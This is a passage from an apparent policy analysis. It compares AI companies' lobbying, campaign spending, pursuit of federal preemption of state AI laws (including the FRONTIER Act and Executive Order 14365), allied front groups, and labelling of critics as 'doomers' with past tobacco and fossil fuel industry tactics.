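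This correlation may exist because the money changed votes or because the companies gave to people who already agreed with them. Goldberg and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations for the oil and gas industry in *Oil and Gas Companies Invest in Legislators That Vote Against the Environment*. In 28 years of contribution records, they found that members who voted against environmental policies went on to receive more money. They concluded that the companies were investing in legislators with a proven record of such votes.

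AI donors seem to be doing much the same. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that "the strategy is to elect kindred spirits" and that AI groups were not trying to win over the unsympathetic. Such money can affect policy without changing anyone's mind, by helping friendly politicians get into office and stay there. But Roberts also pointed out that new members may have little influence over which policies Congress adopts.

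The comparison with tobacco is weakest on an industry's ability to punish politicians who oppose it. When the cigarette companies were fighting Congress in the 1990s, federal law limited a company's political committee to $5,000 per candidate per election. Companies could give unlimited sums to the parties, but they could not legally spend millions from their own treasuries urging voters to reject a particular member of Congress. Court decisions in 2010 removed that barrier. Oil companies have been free to use super PACs since then, but it was the crypto industry that showed how a single industry could use one to punish a critic as a warning to others.

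## Whether overriding state AI laws repeats tobacco's strategy against local laws

Andreessen Horowitz and several other AI companies and investors want Congress to override state AI laws, usually arguing that differing laws are costly for small firms. Tobacco companies also asked higher levels of government to overrule lower ones, to replace strong rules with weak ones. Wanting preemption is therefore poor evidence that a company is copying tobacco. The federal rule the company would accept in exchange for the state laws is better evidence.

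It also matters whether the federal law sets a floor, a national minimum that lets states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules.

### Tobacco and gas

The 1965 labelling law barred states from requiring anything stronger than its caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Congress also stopped the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that had proposed blunter warnings, from requiring any health warning in advertisements until 1969. A second law then barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

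The companies later used these laws as a defence in court. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court agreed that the second law blocked claims that cigarette advertisements should have carried more warnings, though smokers could still sue for fraud. States had to wait until 2009 to regain some control over where and how companies advertised cigarettes.

Restrictions on smoking in public were harder to stop, because hundreds of towns and cities adopted their own. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry couldn't win locally, where a health campaigner might live next door to the mayor, so its first priority was to move the decision to Washington or, failing that, to the state capital. Tina Walls, a Philip Morris executive, gave much the same reason in an internal presentation in 1994. She wanted statewide preemption in all fifty states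 because it would shift the fight from communities back to the legislatures, where the company was stronger.

State lawmakers often combined preemption with a mild restriction. Florida's 1985 law limited smoking in many public places to designated areas and barred cities from doing more. By the late 1990s, about thirty states had at least one law that preempted local tobacco rules. In California, Philip Morris was the main funder of Proposition 188, a 1994 ballot measure that would have set statewide limits on smoking and cancelled stricter local ones. Opponents publicised who was paying for it, and about 70% of voters rejected it. At the end of 2004, 19 states still blocked stricter local rules for workplaces or restaurants, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Five years later, 12 did.

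Fossil fuel companies have benefited from a blunter version of this strategy, in which states block local limits on gas, usually without setting any of their own. Berkeley, California, voted in 2019 to ban gas connections in new buildings. The next year, Arizona barred its cities from doing the same, and by 2023 more than twenty states had similar laws, many of them backed by gas utilities. Supporters said the laws protected people's choice of fuel.

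### The 2025 moratorium

The first major attempt to override state AI laws resembled the gas laws more than the tobacco ones. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a large budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, later wrote that the clause would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

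People disagreed about how much state law the moratorium would have suspended. The institute reads it as sparing laws of general application, such as those against fraud. According to a critical analysis on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee, this clause was drafted only to look like an exception, and AI companies would have escaped "all accountability under state law". Even on the institute's reading, the moratorium offered less than the tobacco law of 1965, which required a warning on every pack.

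Some AI companies had asked for something like the moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium through the American Innovators Network. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in a June 2025 *New York Times* article, calling it too blunt and proposing a federal law that would require developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks.

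The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates opposition to the idea, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that pressure to centralise authority persists.

Pressure for preemption returned within five months. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes reports that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. President Trump supported them, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas objected. Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican opponent, hinted that stronger industry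 lobbying was behind the revival, according to *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His remark is weak evidence of who asked for the revival, since he opposed preemption and only hinted at the lobbying. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

### What the administration did without Congress

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits and limits on federal funding. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Senate's version of the moratorium had used broadband money in a similar way.

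The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each federal step since then. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The White House also intervened in a state legislature. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to what it considered an "unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Tobacco companies had to win over legislatures themselves, whereas in Utah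 federal officials applied the pressure, and nothing on record shows that a company asked them to.

On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency. Its president, Matt Schruers, warned that an "overly restrictive approach" might invite legal challenge. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

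CCIA was also fighting state bills one at a time. It opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March, then asked the governor in May to veto it, saying it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment". The governor signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them against it.

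Next, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Trump's order had told the agency to explain when state laws that make developers alter truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Preemption is implied when Congress has not written it into a statute but a court infers it from a conflict between federal and state law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind judges, but it could help developers argue for preemption in court.

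### Colorado retreats before a ruling

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the main target because it was so broad. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it, and so did the Justice Department. xAI's suit is one of the clearest cases of a company challenging a state AI law in its own name.

No court had ruled on either suit when Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker, disclosure-based replacement on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

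The lawsuits may have hurried Colorado's legislature, but they were not the only cause, since Polis and local businesses had long wanted changes. The order of events still matters for other states, because a legislature that expects years of litigation against the federal government may weaken a law rather than defend it, even if it would probably win. Federal pressure continued after Colorado weakened its law, with the FTC publishing its draft statement seven weeks later.

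### The FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, it would have placed new federal duties on large developers. Accepting those duties was a concession for Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office released a document with the draft that listed state laws the draft would displace, including a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The list also included the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover the most advanced models. The draft also adapted provisions from state laws. Illinois had just passed the first requirement for independent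 audits, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the federal version as a dramatic expansion of it.

Many groups disliked the bargain. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups and labour also opposed it.

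On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state measures. Cigarette companies used the labelling laws against smokers, so that fear is reasonable, whatever the bill's sponsors intended.

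Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced systems, and places greater duties on larger companies.

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
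|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also give a federally licensed verifier continuing access |

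Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Tobacco companies never offered to accept rules this demanding in exchange for preemption.

Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, or incident reporting. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" therefore seems to cover duties that states have already enacted, though a developer and a state could easily disagree about that.

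Under the bill's savings clauses, states could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases. Section 9(b) also doesn't mention direct limits on releasing a model, so a state could perhaps still ban the release of models that fail a safety standard, although developers would probably argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal system.

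In other respects the clause applies more broadly than the duties that replace state law. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. A state could not require a smaller company to disclose how it handles catastrophic risks, even though the federal bill would require nothing of that company. Section 9 also has no expiry date, whereas preemption under the June draft would have ended after three years.

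The bill also leaves a gap in timing, because large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks, but Section 9 does not delay preemption until then. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill overall, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

That praise appeared in *What They're Saying*, a collection from the Office of Lori Trahan that quoted AI safety advocates and policy researchers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The collection quoted no AI developers, and it didn't quote CCIA. Their absence doesn't show that they opposed the bill, but the July version doesn't look like a law that AI companies wrote for themselves.

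On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. The full text is not yet public.

### One state bill under a floor and a ceiling

Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but it required a public safety plan from developers earning at least $500 million a year, regardless of how much they spent on AI.

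Suppose a company has trained a model above the threshold, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would fall $200 million short of the spending test for a large developer, so it would have to publish a report on each new model but not a safety framework. HB 286 would have required the company to produce a safety plan.

If the July version of Section 9(b) became law, Utah could not enforce that requirement, and the company would not have to provide a plan to anyone. If the November version became law, Utah's rule would probably remain in force because it protects people the federal rule leaves out. The two versions would treat the rest of HB 286 as follows.

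| Part of HB 286 | July text (ceiling) | November summary (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Barred | Stands if it is more protective |
| Safety incidents reported to Utah within 15 days | Barred | Stands if it is more protective |
| Child protection plan for large chatbots | Stands, under the exception for minors | Stands |
| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Probably stands, since Section 9 does not mention it | Probably stands |

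The choice makes less difference for the largest developers' safety plans, because they would have to publish a federal framework in any case. But under a floor they might also have to write a Utah plan, perhaps in another format and with other deadlines. The industry's best objection to a floor is that it would leave much of the patchwork in place. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective. With the 15-day deadline, for example, a second report to a state office gives Utah its own information about a dangerous incident, but a developer could call it a duplicate that takes staff away from the emergency. Courts would probably have to settle such disputes one law at a time.

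### What the backers of preemption would accept

In the presentation, Philip Morris stated openly why it wanted preemption. No comparable document from an AI company has become public, so the best evidence of each backer's motives is the federal rule it says it would accept.

Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap most closely resembles the tobacco strategy. It would stop states from regulating model development, and the public could not learn whether a model is dangerous from any of the five disclosures it offers in return. Like the 1965 federal cigarette warning label, the federal rule would be milder than the state rules it displaced. The roadmap would let states keep their general laws and would add federal protections for children. But the firm's concern for startups cannot explain why the largest developers should disclose so little, because Congress could exempt small firms, as the FRONTIER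 Act largely does.

IBM and Meta opposed New York's frontier AI bill on similar grounds, arguing that it would place unworkable burdens on small developers, according to PYMNTS. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, answered that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. CCIA wants a single national standard, but its public warnings have been about federal rules that go too far. When Broadband Breakfast profiled Schruers in late November, it was still unclear whether CCIA would accept federal minimum rules that states could exceed, or agree to audits in return for a federal limit on state rules.

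OpenAI's position has changed since 2025, when it offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state rules, much as tobacco companies used voluntary codes. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed much stricter limits. Their proposal will be more credible if OpenAI supports a bill that makes the limits binding, and less credible if the company keeps asking Congress to suspend state laws first.

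Anthropic does not fit the pattern of using weak rules to prevent stronger ones. It opposed the moratorium, and Amodei's latest plan would give the government power to block dangerous models while letting states go further than the federal rules.

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the Trump White House has been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. That position would suit a company that wanted weak rules, but the administration has its own reasons for it, including competition with China and a general dislike of regulation.

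The case for national rules is also stronger for AI development than it was for indoor smoking. A smoking ban in one city's restaurants doesn't affect diners elsewhere, but a company usually trains a model once and offers it in every state, so one state's rule on training can change the product for everyone. Cigarette packs are a closer comparison, since a single design also served the whole country. A uniform warning on packs was defensible, but Congress chose a weak one and forbade states to improve on it.

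### Where the proposals stand

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The FTC's statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the litigation task force had led to a court ruling that settled how far existing federal law limits the states.

The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Jung (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, argued in June in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require support from both parties. The election gave Democrats a majority in the next House, which strengthens the side that wants a floor. Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would probably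 start from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes, and states can keep enforcing their own rules until a bill becomes law or a court stops them.

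## How large AI lobbying is, and whether the industry speaks with one voice

AI companies are spending more to influence Congress as it debates state AI laws. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its total a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier total, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. But Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

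### What lobbying disclosures count and miss

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies with their own federal lobbyists must report each quarter roughly how much they spent on lobbying. They also list their lobbyists, the subjects and bills they lobbied on, and the parts of government they contacted. For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million and listed seven lobbyists, including three new ones who had all previously worked in government.

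Companies don't have to report whether they lobbied for or against a bill. Anthropic's filing lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on export controls, without giving the company's position. Companies also report one total for all subjects, so the filings don't show how much Meta spent on AI, child safety or privacy. Issue One, in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity for technology companies to the Kids Online Safety Act. A company can ask for a clause like that and report only the name of the bill.

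The law also leaves out many ways of influencing policy. A company doesn't have to list an adviser if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the adviser's work for the company. Research grants and election spending don't count either. Companies can also choose between definitions of lobbying. Anthropic used the Act's definition, which covers only federal lobbying, while Nvidia used one from tax law that also includes state lobbying and appeals to the public. These figures therefore omit most of what companies spent fighting state AI bills, and Nvidia's total is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's.

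Trackers disagree about how to count outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports. A company is supposed to include these firms' fees in its own total, so adding the firms' reports can count the same money twice. Ithildin, an anonymous research site, puts OpenAI's own filings at $5.01 million from late 2023 to the end of 2025. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence, gives the same total, but Ithildin then adds $1.94 million from three outside firms.

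The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, probably does something similar. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own filings for that quarter total only $4.4 million.

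### Fast growth from a low base

The table shows federal lobbying in millions of dollars. Numbers separated by commas are for consecutive quarters, starting with the first quarter of the year unless marked otherwise. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | To the end of 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 (Q4 2023); 0.34, 0.48, 0.43, 0.51 (2024) | 0.56, 0.62, 0.92, 0.89 | 1.02, 1.20 |
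| Anthropic | 0.25 (Q4 2024) | 0.36, 0.92, 1.01, 0.84 | 1.56, 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 (all of 2024) | 4.9 (all year) | 1.29, 1.25 |
| Meta | – | 5.8 (Q3) | 7.1, 5.99, 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 14.8 (all of 2024) | 16.6 (all year) | 4.1, 5.3 |
| Microsoft | about 10.3 (all of 2024) | 10.1 (all year) | 2.6, 3.0 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together, on POGO's wider count | – | about 4.7 (Q3) | about 6.1 (Q2), 7.5 (Q3) |

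Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from LegiList, which lists the company's filings. The Alphabet and Microsoft figures come from Issue One, which Raw Story cited for 2025 and the Tech Oversight Project cited for early 2026. They are higher than some other figures. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), for example, gives Google $3.57 million for the second quarter of 2026. Issue One's Alphabet figures may be higher because it counts more of the company's subsidiaries.

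Percentages make the newer companies' lobbying look larger than it is. *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, reports that Anthropic's spending rose by 494% and OpenAI's by 98.5% between the five quarters before Donald Trump returned to office and the five after. But Anthropic's filings for the later period total $4.7 million, which implies only about $800,000 in the earlier one. Meta spent more than $4.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

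Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, up $3.7 million from a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic together increased their spending by about $3.3 million, which was most of the net rise, but they made up only about 14% of the total. Among the older companies, Google's $3.57 million was almost the same as the $3.6 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025. Meta cut its spending by 15% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

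Food & Water Watch's research director, Amanda Starbuck, says it is "clearly no coincidence" that the lobbying surge matches the White House's friendliness towards the industry. Anthropic is a poor example of this because it increased its lobbying while in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also put export controls on those models. Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury that quarter. A company in that position would need lobbyists whatever it thought about AI regulation.

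Nvidia fits the accusation better. It raised its annual lobbying spending from $640,000 to $4.9 million while trying to sell advanced chips to China. Trump relaxed the ban on those sales in July 2025 and lifted it in December. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which reports these figures, puts Nvidia's lost sales at $50 billion. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump several times that year, so the lobbyists may not be the reason the policy changed.

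Companies also lobby for government help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by PYMNTS, thinks the campaign has been as much about deterring regulation as about winning an industrial policy favorable to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center, so spending ten times as much on lobbying would be a trivial expense relative to their value.

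### The comparison with climate lobbying

In 2018 the sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion in US lobbying on climate change between 2000 and 2016. No AI company has spent close to that, but the comparison is misleading. Brulle's total covers 17 years of lobbying on one subject by everyone involved, from coal companies and electric utilities to the environmental groups that opposed them. The table above shows all lobbying by six companies, on any subject, over about three years.

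A fair comparison would also have to include lobbying by AI companies' opponents. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to preserve copyright protection for music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Brulle's total averages about $118 million a year. The technology companies and trade associations in Issue One's count were spending at a rate of about $84 million a year in the first half of 2026, but that figure covers lobbying on all subjects, so they spent less on AI.

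Total spending on AI lobbying alone would be hard to calculate. If a company reports a single sum for a dozen subjects, a researcher has to either count all of it or estimate the share that concerned AI, and the choice could change the result considerably. Counting lobbyists instead of money has a similar problem. *Generative Influence*, an analysis by Tanglis and O'Grady for Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. That shows how many interests AI affects, but many of those lobbyists work for organisations that use AI or feel threatened by it.

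Such a total would also be hard to split into two sides, the way researchers have split climate lobbying. Anthropic's spending would belong on both sides, because the company wants stricter safety rules but also lobbies for its own commercial interests.

Brulle found that climate lobbying rose when Congress seemed likely to pass a major law. If the new Congress takes up a serious AI bill in 2027, AI lobbying will probably jump for the same reason. That increase would be weak evidence that AI companies had become more hostile to regulation, since a bill's supporters also lobby harder when it might pass.

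### Allied groups and advertising

Some of the largest known spending on public persuasion goes through allied groups. Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy nonprofit, planned to spend $10 million or more on advertising, nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

Critics often call such organisations front groups. The grades below rest only on funding and control that someone has documented.

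| Group | What is documented | Grade as a front group |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | Leading the Future announced it as part of its network; its own donors are not public | Partial |
| Public First Action | Anthropic announced a $20 million gift; many other donors are not public | Partial |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | A California filing names OpenAI as a sponsor | Partial |
| American Innovators Network | Andreessen Horowitz is a named partner; no payment is on record | Absent |
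| TechNet, NetChoice and the Data Center Coalition | They openly represent companies | Absent |

Build American AI and Public First Action get the same grade, although they want different rules. Neither group's name shows its connection to AI investors or developers, but someone who looks the group up can find it. Public First Action's company funding is better documented because Anthropic announced its gift. Build American AI's tax returns will eventually show its total income, but they don't have to name its donors publicly.

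In January 2026, OpenAI signed a form that gives the full name of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who heard only the first part of the name could take the coalition for a parents' group. If it asked parents or charities for support without mentioning OpenAI, it acted as a front group towards them, even though the sponsor's name was in a state database. The form does not show what the coalition told them.

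Trade associations are easier to assess because lobbying for their members is their stated purpose. The Data Center Coalition's name, for example, makes clear whose interests it represents. Its quarterly lobbying spending nearly tripled, from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $360,000 in the third, according to a newsletter archived by Political Emails.

On current evidence, none of these groups is as deceptive as the cigarette companies' Indoor Air International. But outsiders learned how the cigarette companies had hidden their role in that group only after the companies' internal documents came out. Build American AI's grade would rise to "present" if its records showed that AI companies paid for advertisements it presented as independent.

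### Where AI companies lobby together

AI companies have no equivalent of the Tobacco Institute, which spoke for all the big cigarette makers. In the second quarter of 2026, two leading technology trade associations, TechNet and NetChoice, spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively on lobbying, according to Issue One. Nvidia, which lists TechNet among its memberships, spent nearly three times as much on its own lobbying as TechNet did. Trade associations also do public relations work that doesn't appear in lobbying reports, so they may matter more than these sums suggest.

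AI companies also share some lobbyists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, and 31 of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six. Sharing lobbyists would make it easier for the companies to coordinate, but lobbying firms often serve competitors, and two companies can hire the same person for different purposes.

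The companies' lobbying subjects overlap most on what they need to build and run AI. Anthropic's filing includes energy infrastructure, building permits and connections to the electricity grid. Axios lists energy infrastructure among Meta's subjects and cloud computing and infrastructure among OpenAI's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on copyright, where they have similar interests because they train models on other people's work. AI developers probably want much the same thing from Washington on these matters, though their disclosures don't record what they asked for.

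### Where they oppose one another

AI companies disagree about who should regulate AI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state rules. According to the federal lobbying tracker Legis1, Anthropic took a rare position among AI firms by supporting state AI safety laws and opposing a federal ban on them. Anthropic and Nvidia also disagree about chip exports to China. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls, while Nvidia lobbied to sell more chips there.

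POGO's $7.5 million therefore combines money from companies that were lobbying against each other. One of the three companies in that total has campaigned for binding safety rules, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates the case when he says in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

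The tobacco companies were much more united than the AI companies, and for longer. None of the major manufacturers broke ranks until 1996, when Liggett, the smallest of them, began settling with the states. The next year it admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and handed over internal documents. AI companies were divided almost from the start of their political campaign. Their rival election networks, Leading the Future and Public First, began only a few months apart.

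BP's break with other oil companies is a closer precedent for Anthropic's position. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in the 1990s, and in 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, said that companies should not wait for conclusive proof before considering climate policy. But BP kept producing oil and stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that continued to oppose climate rules. Anthropic's position is similar in some ways, because it disagrees with its competitors about regulation but sells the same kind of product and shares their need for electricity and data centres.

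BP left the coalition, but Anthropic has gone further by funding a campaign against the side that OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz had funded. There is also no sign that Anthropic ever belonged to a comparable joint campaign against AI regulation that it could have left. The divisions among AI companies also change from issue to issue, so the split is not simply Anthropic against everyone else.

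BP's later conduct suggests that such a split may not last. In 2007 it joined other companies and environmental groups in asking Congress to limit greenhouse gas emissions. It left that alliance in 2010, while a climate bill was stalled in the Senate, saying the proposals treated some industries unfairly. BP had found it easier to support regulation in general than to accept a particular bill. Anthropic could face a similar choice if Congress advances a binding AI safety law that differs from the one it proposed.

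## Whether calling critics doomers or a cult is an industry tactic

Some investors in AI companies, and some of the companies' allies, call people who ask for rules "doomers" or a "cult". Discrediting critics is one of the ten tactics in the tobacco and fossil fuel record, but a single investor with a website can do it. The tobacco companies planned their attacks, so the comparison depends partly on whether anyone organised the attacks on AI critics.

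### Who used the words

In the 2000s, before the argument about AI, people on internet forums used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages to end industrial civilisation. It later became ordinary slang for anyone who thinks AI will probably end in disaster. In February 2026, after two researchers left Anthropic and OpenAI with public warnings, one commentator wrote that it had been a "good week for the doomers", according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. The remark wasn't obviously hostile.

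On 6 June 2023, Marc Andreessen published an essay of nearly 7,000 words telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI, according to Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*. In the essay, posted on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he described AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers" and said "AI risk" had "developed into a cult" with the hallmarks of an apocalyptic sect. Andreessen had a clear financial stake, since his firm invests in AI companies. That October he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that listed "existential risk" as an enemy of progress. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he went too far near the end.

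David Sacks brought the word "doomer" into the White House. In August 2025 he used it to dispute a prediction, writing on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because five American companies were competing closely and no single model had taken over, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In November he instead alleged a plot, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The *New York Times* reported that month that Sacks or Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he founded, still held at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, though Sacks denied using his office for profit.

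In January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies depend on, complained on a podcast that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". Journalists use the word too. Fortune (2026) used its own phrase, "AI doomer mindset", when it reported Sacks's warnings about pessimism that month.

By September 2026 officials were also attacking effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good. Some members prioritize preventing catastrophes, including ones caused by AI. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that an X account linked to the Department of War declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the White House shared a similar post and that President Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX".

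The exact phrase "doomer cult" is harder to trace to a named speaker. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, uses it to describe a common line of attack on effective altruism. Andreessen's essay applies both "doomer" and "cult" to the same people.

### What tobacco and fossil fuel companies planned

Tobacco companies and their allies called health campaigners zealots and prohibitionists. In 1994 R.J. Reynolds asked in newspaper advertisements whether politicians who wanted to ban cigarettes would go after alcohol, caffeine and fatty food next. Most campaigners were asking for smoke-free workplaces, higher taxes or limits on advertising, so calling them prohibitionists greatly exaggerated their demands.

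Philip Morris's internal files show that it planned to divide its critics. Under Project Sunrise, which began in 1995, the company meant to build relationships with campaigners it considered moderate and to marginalise the others.

Coal and electricity companies tried ridicule. In 1991 they set up the Information Council for the Environment, whose aim, according to its strategy papers, was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The council tested its advertisements in a few small cities. One advertisement asked whether it was Chicken Little who had said the earth was warming. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute wrote a plan to oppose the Kyoto treaty. One of the plan's criteria for success was that the treaty's supporters "appear to be out of touch with reality".

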